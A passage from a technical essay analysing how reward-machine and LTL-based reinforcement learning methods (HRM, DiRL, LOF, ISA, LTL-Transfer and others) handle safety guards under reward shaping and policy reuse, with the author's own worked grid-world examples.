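The last column shows the option with Grześ's remedy. He notes that a state where one run stops can keep its usual potential in runs that continue through it. So the state with coffee can have a potential of 0 for the option that ends there and −0.9 for the option that starts there. The designer would add γ · v(u′) to the option's reward whenever the option stops in a new automaton state u′. This restores the original margins.

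Leaving out the shaping reward on the option's last step is a seemingly easier solution, but it doesn't work in general, as Grześ now shows. He had once proposed the same for the last step of an episode. In the coffee task with a delivery reward of 2, this change would remove the reward for breaking a decoration, but waiting forever would still be worth 1.8, more than delivering the coffee.

### The released code and the results

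The derivation matters only if HRM's options train on shaped rewards, and in the released code they do when the user switches shaping on. In *rm_environment.py*, the code computes an option's reward by taking the value that the reward machine's step function returns, including any shaping, and adding the bonus or the penalty. The call to the step function includes a flag for the end of the environment's episode, but no flag for the end of the option. CRM makes the same call with the same arguments, so both receive the same shaping reward for the same step. This shaping reward is correct for CRM, which goes on to learn from u1, but not for an option that ends at u1.

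The code also lets the user choose a separate discount factor for computing v. A lower factor reduces the potentials of states far from the end of the task, but it doesn't help the coffee option, because u1 is one edge from the reward and v(u1) is 1 for any discount factor.

On the office grid, shaping improved CRM and plain Q-learning but made HRM worse, and Toro Icarte and colleagues couldn't establish why. In further experiments, shaping slightly improved HRM for some combinations of r⁺ and starting values but worsened it for most.

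The shrunken margin is a possible cause, since it would explain why shaping hurt HRM but not CRM, and why r⁺ and the starting values mattered. But with r⁺ = 1, the coffee task meets the condition above, so the derivation predicts slower learning on that task, not a worse final policy. The starting value of 2 could also have hurt HRM by itself. It was meant to be optimistic, but with shaping the office option can earn up to 3, so it may explore less than the designers intended.

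In the water world, shaping made every method, including CRM, worse on the multitask test. The early stop can't explain that, so shaping must have had some other problem there too. Running HRM on the office grid with the potential set to 0 at the end of each option would directly test the early-stop explanation.

### DiRL pays for being close

An edge policy that earns reward only for a safe arrival learns slowly, so Jothimurugan and colleagues train on a shaped reward instead. For this, each predicate has to return a number that is positive where the predicate is true and zero or negative where it is false. "Reach x", for instance, returns 1 minus the distance to x. "And" takes the smaller of two numbers and "or" the larger. If a single safety condition covers the whole edge, the reward for each step is

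(number for the target region) + min(0, safety margin)

The safety margin is the numerical value of the "avoid" predicate, such as the agent's distance from the edge of the obstacle, with distances inside the obstacle counted as negative. Safe states receive no penalty, and the penalty for unsafe states increases the deeper the agent is inside the hazard.

This shaping rewards the agent for where it is, not for the change from one state to the next. It is therefore not potential-based, and it may change which policy is best. Also, once the agent crosses a decoration, the run has failed the strict test, but the agent still gets the same reward for the remaining steps as it would have without the violation.

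Take the familiar layout, with the coffee four steps away in a straight line and a decoration on the second cell. Two more decorations flank the first, one on each side, so the shortest detour takes eight steps. Distances are in grid steps, the safety margin on a decoration is −0.5, and an episode lasts 20 steps without discounting. (The layout and its figures are the author's own.)

The agent earns −2, −1.5, 0 and 1 if it walks straight to the coffee. If it then stays there, it earns 1 on each of the remaining 16 steps, for a total of 13.5. The detour keeps it further from the coffee for longer, so its eight steps earn −14, and the remaining 12 steps raise the total to −2. The decoration takes only half a point off the agent's total, so training will favour the straight line by a wide margin, even though that route fails the strict test every time.

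Would it help to end the episode when the agent touches the decoration? Jothimurugan and colleagues describe nine-room episodes of 20 steps and no rule for ending them early at a violation. Such a rule would help in this layout only if reaching the coffee didn't end the episode as well:

| What ends the episode early | Straight line | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | −2 |
| Reaching the coffee | −2.5 | −14 |
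| Touching a decoration | −3.5 | −2 |
| Either of the two | −3.5 | −14 |

In the last row, breaking the decoration is attractive because it stops the negative rewards, as it did in HRM with step costs.

A designer could increase the penalty for a violation by scaling up the "avoid" predicate, since only the sign of its value affects the logic. In a full 20-step episode, the margin on the decoration would have to fall below −8.5 for the detour to be the better route. A large violation counts twice, because "ensuring" also adds the safety condition to the target region, and "and" takes the smaller value. But the right scale depends on the length of the detour, which the designer may not know in advance.

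On an edge that joins two conditions, b₁ for the first part and b₂ for the rest, DiRL does keep a flag that records whether b₁ has held so far. While b₁ has held, a state incurs no penalty if it satisfies either condition. Once b₁ has failed, a state must satisfy b₂ to avoid a penalty. The flag determines which condition applies, but it doesn't cancel later rewards when the run has already failed.

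Potential-based shaping could reward progress without this side effect. Suppose the agent gets the strict reward of 1 for arriving safely, and the potential is minus the distance to the coffee until the episode ends, when it becomes 0. Without discounting, shaping adds 4 to every run from this starting point, so the straight line is worth 4 and the detour 5. The policy would need to know whether it has already touched a decoration, since the strict reward depends on that (author's own suggestion).

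### The planner still uses the strict test

DiRL protects against this by using the shaped reward only for training and still computing edge costs from the strict test. In the layout above, the coffee policy would have a success rate of 0, which would give its edge an infinite cost, so the planner would choose a different coffee machine if the task allowed one. Shaping can therefore produce a policy that ignores the guard, but the strict test still counts its violations as failures.

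But the strict test doesn't repair the policy. If there is only one coffee machine, DiRL finds no usable path even though a safe detour exists. It also can't train the next edge, because no safe run has arrived to provide starting states.

DiRL used shaped rewards in the rooms experiments and still learned good policies, probably because walking around an obstacle inside a room adds little distance. A longer detour would be a harder test. If Ambadkar and colleagues trained DiRL with the same shaped reward, the reward's distance term may partly explain why DiRL's policy preferred the narrow passage in their experiment.

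## What if touching the hazard costs reward but does not change the automaton state?

A reward machine can penalize contact with a hazard instead of sending the automaton into a sink state. For example, it might subtract 1 from the reward for every step the agent spends in lava, while the task continues as before. The automaton state doesn't change, so a rule that stops the option when the state changes can't protect the agent. An option avoids such a hazard only if its own reward includes the penalty.

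### Lava on a self-loop

Here is the coffee task with lava in place of the decorations:

| Automaton state | Guard | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (no coffee yet) | ¬coffee ∧ ¬lava | u0 | 0 |
| u0 | ¬coffee ∧ lava | u0 | −1 |
| u0 | coffee | u1 | 0 |
| u1 (has coffee) | ¬office ∧ ¬lava | u1 | 0 |
| u1 | ¬office ∧ lava | u1 | −1 |
| u1 | office | done | 1 |

The guards on u0's two self-loops combine to "no coffee", so lava no longer affects which state comes next, only the reward. An LTL formula can't express this, because a run either satisfies "no lava until coffee" or breaks it. The designer therefore has to set the penalty for touching lava.

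HRM's coffee option stops when the automaton leaves u0, so it keeps running after the agent touches lava and still collects its bonus at the coffee. A success test that only checks whether the automaton reached u1 counts the run as a success. A list of labels to avoid also omits the lava if it contains only labels that change the automaton state.

HRM keeps the guard anyway, because its options receive the machine's own reward at every step, including on self-loops. Take the familiar four-step line and eight-step detour to the coffee, with lava in place of the decoration, r⁺ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If lava costs c per step, the straight line is worth 0.729 − 0.9c to the option and the detour 0.478. At c = 1, the straight line is worth −0.171, so the option takes the detour. An option trained only to reach the coffee values the straight line at 0.729 whatever the lava costs. (The figures for this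 layout are the author's own.)

However, HRM's bonus weakens the guard. The option takes the detour only if the lava penalty exceeds 0.279. For a policy that learns the whole task, with the office ten steps beyond the coffee, a penalty of 0.097 is enough, because its only positive reward is further away and a four-step delay loses less of it. With a penalty of 0.2, HRM's option walks through the lava while CRM goes around it.

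A designer could make the option stop at the lava as well, but this would change the task. The option would lose its whole bonus there even if the lava penalty were only 0.01, so it would take the detour even when crossing was better. One advantage of a self-loop penalty over a sink is that an agent can't use it to escape step penalties.

### How the Logical Options Framework prices a hazard

Araki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Logical Options Framework*, build a whole method on such costs. The method, LOF for short, starts by splitting the task into a goal part, which lists what must happen, and a safety part, which lists what must never happen. For the coffee task with decorations, these are

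goal part: eventually (coffee ∧ eventually office)

safety part: always ¬decoration

Only the goal part becomes the automaton that tracks progress. The events fall into three groups: subgoals such as coffee, safety events such as decorations, and events outside the agent's control, such as a phone call cancelling an errand.

LOF then trains one option per subgoal, which may start anywhere and ends only at that subgoal. Its reward at each step is the environment's reward minus a penalty for any safety event. In the experiments with obstacles, each step has a penalty of 1, touching an obstacle adds a penalty of 1,000, and there is no discounting.

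For each option o, LOF also records R_o(s), the total reward it can expect to collect between state s and its subgoal. This is what the high-level policy uses for planning. Without discounting or outside events, and with equal weight on all automaton states, the planning rule simplifies to

Q(f, s, o) = R_o(s) + V(f′, s_o)

V(f, s) = the largest Q(f, s, o) over all options o

Here f is the automaton state, s_o is the place where option o ends, and f′ is the automaton state after the agent arrives there. LOF applies the two lines repeatedly until the values stop changing, which is called value iteration. This needs no further experience from the environment, because R_o already includes the reward lost on each trip.

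In the earlier layout with two coffee machines, A is four steps away across a decoration or eight by a detour, B is six clear steps away, and the office is five steps from either. LOF requires each subgoal to be a single place, so the machines are separate subgoals with separate options. Reaching A across the decoration gives a total reward of −1,004 and the detour gives −8, so the option for A takes the detour. The full route to the office then totals −8 − 5 = −13 through A and −6 − 5 = −11 through B, so the planner chooses B (author's own example).

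Planning over whole trips also avoids some of HRM's short-sightedness. In an example from Araki and colleagues, a parent must either pick up a child or buy groceries, and then go home. Picking up the child costs 2 and buying groceries costs 3, but the trip home costs 5 from the child and 2 from the shop. A greedy planner picks up the child because that step costs less, for a total of 7, while LOF chooses the groceries, for a total of 5.

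### Finishing comes before safety

With a penalty of 1,000 for touching an obstacle, LOF options take very little risk. If a shorter route saves d steps but touches an obstacle once with probability p, the option takes it only when 1,000 · p < d. For a saving of four steps, p must be below 0.4 per cent, whereas the limit for HRM was 34 per cent at γ = 0.9 (author's own calculation).

But if the only way to the coffee crosses a decoration, the option crosses it. Every step has a negative reward and the run ends only at the subgoal, so the total penalty for staying away grows without limit, while the penalty for crossing the decoration is 1,000. Araki and colleagues acknowledge that in such a case their method guarantees that the agent completes the goal part of the task, but not that it respects the safety part.

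They suggest ending the run at a violation if safety should come first. With the rewards above, that isn't enough. Suppose the decoration is on the second step of the only path. Stepping on it ends the run with a total reward of −1,002, which is better than waiting forever, so the option would break the decoration without getting the coffee. Ending the run works only if a time limit keeps the total penalty for waiting below the penalty for the violation, or if the violation's penalty is larger than the penalty for any amount of waiting (author's own derivation).

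### One price in every automaton state

In this version of LOF, the same safety penalty applies in every automaton state. The option doesn't receive the state of the goal automaton, so its route can't depend on whether the agent already has coffee. The planner can multiply the reward of a whole option by a weight for each automaton state, but this scales step and hazard penalties together, and only after the options have learned their routes.

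Now suppose the task forbids decorations only until the agent has coffee. The condition refers to coffee, which is a subgoal, so the formula no longer splits into two independent parts. If the designer nevertheless has to choose a single cost, there are two possibilities. Let the way to the coffee take four steps across a decoration or eight around it, and the way from there to the office five steps across another decoration or 15 around it. (The layout is the author's own.)

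| Cost of a decoration | Way to the coffee | Way to the office | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 everywhere | 8, around | 15, around | 23 |
| 0 everywhere | 4, across | 5, across | 9, but breaks the rule |
| 1,000 before coffee, 0 afterwards | 8, around | 5, across | 13 |

Charging everywhere keeps the guard but also enforces it where it no longer applies. Charging nowhere drops it.

In this small task, a designer could train the coffee option with the penalty for touching decorations and the office option without it, since each runs in only one automaton state. That stops working if the agent must also fetch mail, either before or after the coffee, because the mail option would then need to avoid decorations on some trips but not on others (author's own suggestion).

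### When the safety rule has its own automaton

Araki and colleagues give a general version of LOF in an appendix, where the safety part is also an automaton and each option's policy depends on both the environment state and the safety automaton's state. For "no decoration until coffee", the safety automaton needs two states, "decorations forbidden" and "decorations allowed". Touching a decoration carries a penalty of 1,000 in the first state and none in the second, and getting coffee moves the automaton from the first to the second.

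LOF doesn't allow a subgoal to appear in the safety part, so the designer adds a "safety twin" of coffee, a separate event that is true in the same place. Training must then produce a policy for every state of the safety automaton, including those the agent reaches only late in the task. Araki and colleagues suggest learning these policies in parallel, as QRM does. Each new option must also receive the current safety state when it starts. The mail option can then go around decorations before the agent reaches the coffee and straight across them afterwards.

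They say that without the twin and the extra policies, the safety rule can't change when the agent reaches a subgoal, because the options train independently. Even with these additions, the options can be reused only for new goals. A new safety rule requires retraining them, because a hazard can be in many places and affect the route to any subgoal.

The general version also makes planning harder. In the simple version, planning is based only on where each option ends, but the general version must also account for the safety state at the end, which may depend on what happened on the way.

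Suppose the rule is that decorations are forbidden once the agent carries mail (author's own example). The route to the coffee passes the mail cell, and because the floor is slippery, the agent lands on that cell in 30 per cent of runs. From the coffee, the office is 15 steps away if the agent has the mail and five if it doesn't, so the expected length of that trip is 0.3 · 15 + 0.7 · 5 = 8 steps. The planner needs the 30 per cent figure to calculate this, and LOF must estimate it from experience.

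The option isn't rewarded for ending in a particular safety state. Suppose the floor isn't slippery, and the coffee is four steps away through the mail cell or six steps away around it. The coffee option takes the four-step route because its return ends at the coffee. The two trips then take 4 + 15 = 19 steps, when 6 + 5 = 11 was possible. The planner can learn that this plan takes 19 steps, but it can't make the option go around the mail.

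Araki and colleagues prove that LOF earns as much reward as the best policy over single actions if every option reaches its subgoal and the high-level policy reaches the end of the task. Their proof uses the general version. The mail example suggests that, in this version, the theorem also requires that the safety state at the end of an option not affect later costs (author's own derivation).

### Tests of the Logical Options Framework

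The 2021 experiments use only the simple version, in which the hazard never depends on the automaton state. In a grid world, an agent delivers packages to three locations and has a home base. In one task it visits all four places in a fixed order, in one it chooses between two packages, in one a delivery may be canceled, and the last combines these features. In all four tasks, the agent must avoid obstacles from start to finish.

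Araki and colleagues trained ten policies for each task and method over 1,600 episodes of 100 steps. LOF reached optimal or near-optimal returns. The greedy planner levelled off at lower returns on the two tasks with a choice of packages, and options without an automaton couldn't do the tasks. QRM also reached the optimum but took much longer. The researchers attribute this to QRM's sparse reward, which arrives only at the end of the task, and don't claim that LOF is inherently more efficient.

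For a new task with the same subgoals and obstacles, LOF reused its options and found a new high-level policy in 10 to 50 steps of value iteration, or 50 to 250 steps of Q-learning.

The maximum return requires a path without obstacles, so a policy that reaches it has kept the "avoid the hazard" condition. Scores near the maximum are less informative because returns are scaled between the lowest and highest possible. If the lowest is the return of an agent that stands on an obstacle for all 100 steps, it is −100,100, and a single collision lowers the scaled score by only about 1 per cent (author's own calculation). A count of collisions would have shown whether policies with these scores avoided the obstacles.

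Two other environments use robot arms and contain no obstacles. In the one where the arm reaches for coloured balls, QRM eventually overtook LOF. The subgoals there are regions instead of single places, and QRM could learn to swing through them in a way that helped the next movement.

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) uses LOF as a baseline on five navigation tasks, one of which has a safety condition that applies only until the first subgoal. Each option trained for 5 million steps. LOF typically didn't earn high rewards. The paper's explanation is that the reward counted steps spent near the final goal, while LOF's options learn to reach a place but not to stay there. This explanation doesn't involve the hazard.

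### Estimating the cost from the largest self-loop reward

Negative self-loops come up in the reward shaping used in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025). The agent learns to recognise events such as "red" or "triangle" from labelled example runs, and can then train on any reward machine that uses those events. To speed up training, it estimates how much reward it can still earn from environment state s and automaton state u, and receives the changes in this estimate as the shaping reward.

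The estimate treats each edge out of u as an imaginary option that makes the edge's guard true as fast as possible. Let W be the discounted value of earning 1 for doing so. If it takes exactly k steps, W = γᵏ. For an edge to u′ with reward r, the estimate is

r_self · (1 − W) / (1 − γ) + W · (r + γ · v(u′))

and the agent uses the largest result over all edges out of u. The second term is the reward for taking the edge plus a rough value v(u′) for the rest of the task. The first adds up the self-loop rewards on the way there, since (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ) equals 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹.

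An automaton state can have several self-loops with different rewards, but the formula uses only one reward, r_self. Li and colleagues set it to the largest. In their example, the agent stands in lava and loses 1 per step until it gets out. The only self-loop has a reward of −1, so r_self is −1. If getting out takes five steps at γ = 0.9, W is 0.590 and the estimate is −4.10, which correctly includes the lava penalty.

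Now the agent walks to a coffee machine instead, five steps away with lava all along the path. Reaching the coffee pays 1 and ends the task. The last column is the author's own calculation, with self-loop rewards counted as in the formula.

| Self-loop rewards | r_self | Estimate | Return on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 on every step | −1 | −3.50 | −3.50 |
| 0 on floor, −1 in lava | 0 | 0.590 | −3.50 |
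| −0.1 on floor, −1.1 in lava | −0.1 | 0.181 | −3.91 |

If the machine has a self-loop for ordinary floor, the estimate leaves out the extra penalty for lava, even when the agent is surrounded by lava and can't use the self-loop with the smaller penalty. A coffee across a lava field then has the same estimate as one across an empty room.

Adding "no lava" to the guard of the coffee edge doesn't help. Li and colleagues set the value of an "and" guard to the smaller of its parts' values. The value for "no lava" is usually high, because one step onto ordinary floor satisfies it, so the smaller value is still the one for coffee. The guard also applies only to the step on which the agent takes the edge.

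A designer could instead give "in the lava" its own automaton state. Its only self-loop would have a cost of 1, so the estimate would include the lava's cost once the agent stood in it. While the agent was on the floor, the estimate would still assign zero cost to walking to the coffee, because it leaves out the chance of entering another automaton state first. In HRM, the same change would make the coffee option stop at the lava and lose its bonus (author's own suggestion).

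Li and colleagues say that rewarding self-loops are generally hard to handle, particularly when one state has several. They list the assumption about the largest reward and the rough value v(u′) as clear sources of error. They also warn that an imaginary option may trigger another edge before the intended one. The estimate can therefore miss both a hazard that leads to a sink and one that reduces reward on a self-loop.

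The policy trains on the machine's own rewards, including the −1 for each step in lava, so these errors don't remove the guard from its reward. The estimate affects training only through shaping. With standard potential-based shaping, the errors could slow learning but could not change which policy is best.

In their experiments, however, the researchers add v′ − v at each step instead of γv′ − v, where v and v′ are the estimates before and after the step. They report that this worked significantly better but gave up some theoretical guarantees. The two terms differ by (1 − γ)v′, so at the γ of 0.97 used in their grid world, the policy earns an extra 3 per cent of the new estimate on every step (author's own derivation). If the estimate leaves out the lava, that error becomes part of the reward the policy maximises.

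None of the seven task descriptions in the experiments calls for a negative self-loop. The closest task is a grid task in which the agent must visit a red, a blue and a green object in order and avoid all triangles. Touching a triangle ends the episode with a reward of −1, so this hazard is a sink with a penalty. Over five training runs, agents with the full method reached an average return of 1.00, the maximum, compared with 0.23 without shaping and 0.97 with shaping based only on the automaton state. The estimate doesn't account for triangles on the way to an object, but the agents learned to avoid them from the machine's own penalty.

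## Can a subpolicy be reused where the guard is different?

A subpolicy can safely move to a new task if its training already ruled out everything that the new task forbids. But a policy that learned to fetch coffee when decorations didn't matter may walk over them in a task that forbids it. Some methods reuse policies without comparing the old and new prohibitions. LTL-Transfer compares them, and the agent refuses the task if it finds no safe match.

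### Sharing by exit formula

The simplest kind of reuse happens inside a single automaton. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) describes ISA, a method that learns the automaton from the agent's own runs while the agent learns its policies. A subgoal automaton has one accepting state and one rejecting state, which is a sink. Its edges carry formulas. It has no explicit self-loops; it stays in its current state when a label triggers no edge.

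One version of ISA trains an option for each edge. The option for formula φ in automaton state u stops when a label triggers any edge out of u, or when the episode ends. Its policy, however, depends only on φ. ISA keeps a dictionary with one value function per formula, so if two automaton states both have an edge with the formula "coffee", their options use the same policy. The reward for each step is

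- r_success if the label satisfies φ
- r_deadend if the episode has just ended in failure
- r_step in all other cases

The basic version sets these to 1, 0 and 0. A "guided" version uses 1, −250 and −0.01 on the office grid, where 250 is the maximum length of an episode.

The stopping rule contains the self-loop guard of u, but the reward doesn't depend on u. The policy learns about a hazard only because the environment ends the episode there. If the environment let the agent continue after breaking a decoration, and only the automaton moved to its rejecting state, the option would stop but still receive the ordinary r_step. The value of that move would still include the coffee further along the path, and the reward would not reflect the guard (author's own derivation).

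The same rule also helps with harmless detours from the plan. In HRM, the coffee option loses its bonus if the agent picks up the mail. In ISA, the option also stops at the mail, but its value estimate continues past that point, so a four-step path across the mail cell keeps its full value of 0.729 at γ = 0.9.

For a new formula, ISA can copy the value function of a similar one and continue training from it. It measures similarity by counting the events that both formulas require, and ignores the events they exclude. The value function for "coffee and no decoration" can therefore start as a copy of the one for "coffee". Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that counting the excluded events worked less well, because most of them are only there to stop two edges from triggering at once.

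### Two states that forbid different events

An example task forbids decorations until the agent has visited A, and forbids mail from then on. The agent may fetch the coffee in either stage, so the automaton has an edge with the formula "coffee" from state u, where decorations are forbidden, and another from state w, where mail is forbidden. The environment ends the episode when the agent reaches whichever is currently forbidden.

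The agent can reach the coffee in four steps across a decoration, six across the mail cell, or eight on a clear path. With separate policies, it would take the mail route in u and the decoration route in w. With a shared policy, the value of stepping onto a decoration is averaged over both states, weighted by how often the agent does so in each. The table uses the basic rewards and γ = 0.9, and assumes that crossings are split between u and w in the same proportion as coffee trips (author's own example).

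| Route | Value in u | Value in w | Shared, half the trips in w | Shared, 80% of trips in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the decoration, 4 steps | 0 | 0.729 | 0.365 | 0.583 |
| Across the mail, 6 steps | 0.590 | 0 | 0.295 | 0.118 |
| Clear, 8 steps | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 |

The shared policy's only input is the agent's position, so it can't behave differently in the two states, u and w. If the agent makes half its trips in each state, the policy takes the clear path in both. This is safe but slow, because the policy obeys each prohibition even in the state where that prohibition doesn't apply. If 80 per cent of the trips happen in w, the policy crosses the decoration in both states and fails the task every time the agent fetches coffee in u.

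The guided version is much more cautious. With a penalty of 250 and the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, the decoration route has a lower expected return than the clear one once more than about 0.03 per cent of crossings happen in u (author's own calculation). In effect, the shared policy avoids everything that any of its states forbids. If every route to the coffee crosses either a decoration or the mail, wandering earns a higher return than reaching the coffee, even though each state on its own has a permitted route.

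The experiments did not test whether a subpolicy can be reused under a different guard. In the three office tasks, breaking a decoration ends the episode in every automaton state, so all states that share a policy have the same hazard. The crafting and water-world tasks have no dead ends. Across 20 runs on sets of random office grids, the options learned faster than QRM. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues attribute this to each option being able to learn before the agent has ever completed the whole task.

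### A called machine forgets its caller's condition

The same group later let one reward machine call another, much as a program calls a subroutine. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, use crafting tasks as examples. To make a book, the agent needs paper and leather, and a machine for each of these can also serve other recipes. (These hierarchies have nothing to do with the HRM method of Toro Icarte and colleagues beyond the similar name.)

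Each call has a context, a formula that must hold for the call to begin. In the book task, the context on one of the two calls requires the other call's first ingredient to be absent, so a step with both ingredients doesn't start both machines. If the called machine immediately calls a third, both calls' contexts must hold.

A context does not enforce a guard such as "no decoration" throughout a call. It applies only to the label that starts the call by triggering the first edge inside the called machine. After that, the context is "true". The caller's other edges are also inactive until the called machine has finished.

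Take a "deliver" machine that waits for coffee and then for the office. The caller starts it under the context "no decoration", and also has an edge of its own that leads to a rejecting state if the agent breaks a decoration. A run goes as follows (author's own derivation):

1. On the way to the coffee, the caller is still in charge. A broken decoration triggers its edge to the rejecting state, and the task fails.
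2. The agent picks up the coffee without breaking anything. The label satisfies the context, so the call begins.
3. On the way to the office, only the "deliver" machine reads the labels. It has no edge for decorations, so the agent can break one, reach the office and complete the task.

Without the caller's extra edge, even the first leg is unprotected. If a label includes a broken decoration, the call doesn't start, but the hierarchy stays in the same state, so the agent can still start the call a few steps later.

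A designer can fix this by giving the "deliver" machine its own rejecting edge, because reaching a rejecting state inside any called machine fails the whole task. But then the prohibition applies to every caller, and a task that tolerates broken decorations needs a second "deliver" machine without that edge. With k prohibitions that callers can switch on or off independently, the designer may need up to 2ᵏ versions of the machine (author's own estimate). These extra versions undo part of the saving in states that a hierarchy can provide. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that flattening a hierarchy into one machine can increase the number of states exponentially. In the examples used for their proof, a hierarchy with ten levels has 30 states and its flat equivalent has 1,025.

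The policies at the bottom of the hierarchy again belong to formulas. A policy earns 1 when the label satisfies both its formula and the context, and 0 otherwise, and future rewards are counted as zero after a dead end. Because all these policies learn from the same stored experience, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues assume that dead ends are the same in every task. They note that training becomes unstable if the same experience counts as a dead end for one task but not for another. This is the conflict between u and w again. They leave it to future work to develop policies that take the current dead ends as an input.

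The hardest crafting maps have a lava cell in each of four rooms, and lava is fatal in every task. On these maps, the agent learned the more complex tasks faster with a hierarchy than with an equivalent flat machine. Reuse was safe throughout because the prohibition on lava was the same in every machine.

### LTL-Transfer compares both guards

LTL-Transfer (Liu et al., 2022) records what each policy avoided in training. It starts from policies that LPOPL has learned for a set of training tasks, one for each remaining formula. Each policy corresponds to an automaton state and may leave that state by different edges depending on where the agent starts. For example, the agent may collect the axe first if it starts near the axe, or the wood if it starts near the trees.

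LTL-Transfer therefore runs every policy several times from every position on the map and counts how often each edge triggers. It then stores a separate option for each edge, with four parts:

- the policy
- e₁, the self-loop guard of the automaton state in which the policy trained
- e₂, the guard of the edge that the option is supposed to trigger
- f(s), the share of runs from position s that triggered this edge

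For a new task, the agent builds the automaton and looks for stored options that fit each edge. It deletes the edges that no option fits. If a path to the accepting state remains, the agent picks the fitting option with the highest f(s) for its current position and runs it until e₁ fails or the automaton changes state. If the automaton hasn't changed state, the agent discards that option and tries the next. It stops when no options are left.

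Liu and colleagues propose two definitions of "fits". Write *stay* for the self-loop guard of the new task's current state, *target* for the guard of the edge the agent wants to trigger, and *sink* for the guard of the edge into the sink. The Constrained condition is

e₁ implies *stay*, and e₂ implies *target*.

Any label the option allows along the way must keep the new automaton in its current state, and any label that completes the option must make it take the intended edge.

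The Relaxed condition asks for less:

- some label satisfies both e₁ and *stay*
- some label satisfies both e₂ and *target*
- no label satisfies both e₁ and *sink*
- no label satisfies both e₂ and *sink*
- no label satisfies both e₂ and *stay*

The first two lines require that the option can do the job. The next two keep the new automaton out of the sink state, and the last ensures that completing the option changes the automaton's state.

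Suppose the agent starts the coffee-and-mail task with an option from the task "get coffee", where e₁ = "no coffee" and e₂ = "coffee". In the new task's first state, *stay* is "no coffee and no mail". A label with mail but no coffee satisfies e₁ but not *stay*, so the Constrained condition rejects the option. The Relaxed condition accepts it because picking up mail doesn't lead to a sink. HRM's coffee option and the Constrained condition both treat harmless mail like a broken vase, while the Relaxed condition distinguishes the two (author's own example).

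Any usable option that meets the Constrained condition also meets the Relaxed one. The automaton is deterministic, so no label satisfies more than one of *stay*, *target* and *sink*. If e₁ lies entirely within *stay*, it can't overlap with *sink*, and the other checks follow similarly (author's own derivation).

### Wood, but not before the axe

In Liu and colleagues' axe-and-wood example, the agent has learned only "get the axe" and "get wood". If the new task is to get the axe and then wood, and nothing is prohibited, the agent runs the two policies in that order. It may cross some wood on the way to the axe, which is harmless as long as it collects wood again afterwards.

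Now let the task be "collect wood, but not before the axe":

(eventually wood) ∧ (¬wood until axe)

In the first state of its automaton, the guards are

*stay*: ¬axe ∧ ¬wood

*target*: axe ∧ ¬wood

*sink*: wood ∧ ¬axe

There is also an edge straight to the accepting state for a step with both axe and wood, but it is never taken because each map cell holds at most one object.

The option from "get the axe" has e₁ = ¬axe and e₂ = axe. The label {wood} satisfies e₁, because the agent doesn't have the axe yet. But it doesn't satisfy *stay*, so the Constrained condition fails, and it satisfies *sink*, so the Relaxed condition fails too. The option from "get wood" doesn't help, because its exit leads directly to the sink. The agent therefore has no way out of the first state and reports failure without taking a step.

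The option from "get wood" could have been reused on the second leg. Once the agent has the axe, the automaton stays in the same state until the agent reaches wood, and the option has exactly those guards. But the whole task still can't be completed, because one prohibition is missing on the first leg.

If the agent had trained on a stricter task that forbade both wood and iron before the axe, e₁ would be "no axe, no wood and no iron". Every label that satisfies this also satisfies *stay*, so the agent could use that option here, although it would take an unnecessary detour around the iron.

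### When the guards match but the policy goes elsewhere

An option can have the right guards even if its policy never learned to avoid wood. Suppose one training task was to collect an axe and wood in either order. The self-loop guard in its first state is "no axe and no wood", because collecting either one counts as progress. The option for the axe edge has e₂ = axe ∧ ¬wood. Both guards are identical to those of the new task, so the option passes both conditions.

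From a position near the axe, the reused policy goes to the axe without touching wood, as the new task requires. But where collecting the wood first makes the trip shorter, the policy goes to the wood, which was a useful step in training but leads to the sink state in the new task. Comparing guards can't detect this problem because a self-loop guard doesn't record whether an event was a hazard or a goal (author's own derivation).

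On a deterministic map, the value f(s) can reveal the mistake, because it is 1 where the policy goes to the axe and 0 where it goes to the wood. The agent prefers the option with the highest f(s), so it avoids walking to the wood by mistake if it has a better option. But the published pseudocode sets no minimum for f(s). If this is the only option that fits, the agent runs it even at f(s) = 0 and walks to the wood. Skipping options with f(s) = 0 would prevent this on a deterministic map. The experiments recorded no such violation, so the code may already skip these options, or the situation may never have come up.

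### Results on 500 unseen tasks

The 2022 experiments used four Minecraft-like maps of 19 by 19 cells with nine types of object. Moves always had the intended effect. Liu and colleagues generated tasks with three kinds of ordering between two objects a and b:

| Ordering | Formula | Can the agent fail for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | ¬b until a | yes, by touching b too early |
| Soft | eventually (a ∧ eventually b) | no |
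| Strictly soft | as soft, but b must come on a later step than a | no |

Of the other two sets, one had tasks with no ordering and the other had tasks that mixed all three kinds. Each of the five sets had 50 formulas for training and 100 for testing, for a total of 500 test tasks.

After training on the 50 mixed formulas, LTL-Transfer with the Relaxed condition completed over 90 per cent of the 500 test tasks and never entered a sink. However, 300 of the test tasks contain no prohibition, and the agent completed all of them. It therefore needed to complete only 150 of the other 200, or 75 per cent, to reach 90 per cent overall (own calculation). Tasks with hard orderings were the most difficult for it.

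The zero violations are more informative, since the hard and mixed sets gave the agent many chances to touch an object too early. LTL2Action, which uses a single network for all formulas, broke prohibitions about as often as an agent that moved at random for 500 steps. But LTL2Action had to learn what "until" means from the same 50 training formulas that LTL-Transfer had, while LTL-Transfer gets the meaning from the automaton. The result shows that 50 formulas were too few for the network, which might still learn to respect a guard if trained on more.

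LPOPL on its own did worse than random moves. It attempts a task only if the remaining formula appeared in training.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a mock household laid out as 25 grid cells. In simulation, the robot learned two tasks: fetch a book before going to desk A, and fetch juice before going to desk B. They then listed ten new tasks. Eight were deliveries such as "take the book to desk B, then the juice to desk A", which the robot could assemble from what it had learned. The other two required it to visit all four places in a strict order, and it aborted as expected.

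The reason for the abort is the same as with the axe. One of the two tasks begins with the book and forbids touching the juice until the robot has been to desk A. The stored option for the book has the self-loop guard "no book and no desk A", which permits juice, so both conditions reject the option (author's own derivation). None of the eight deliveries contains a prohibition. The robot trials therefore show that the robot declines a task when it has no suitable option, but they don't show that it can carry out a new task with a prohibition.

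### What refusing costs

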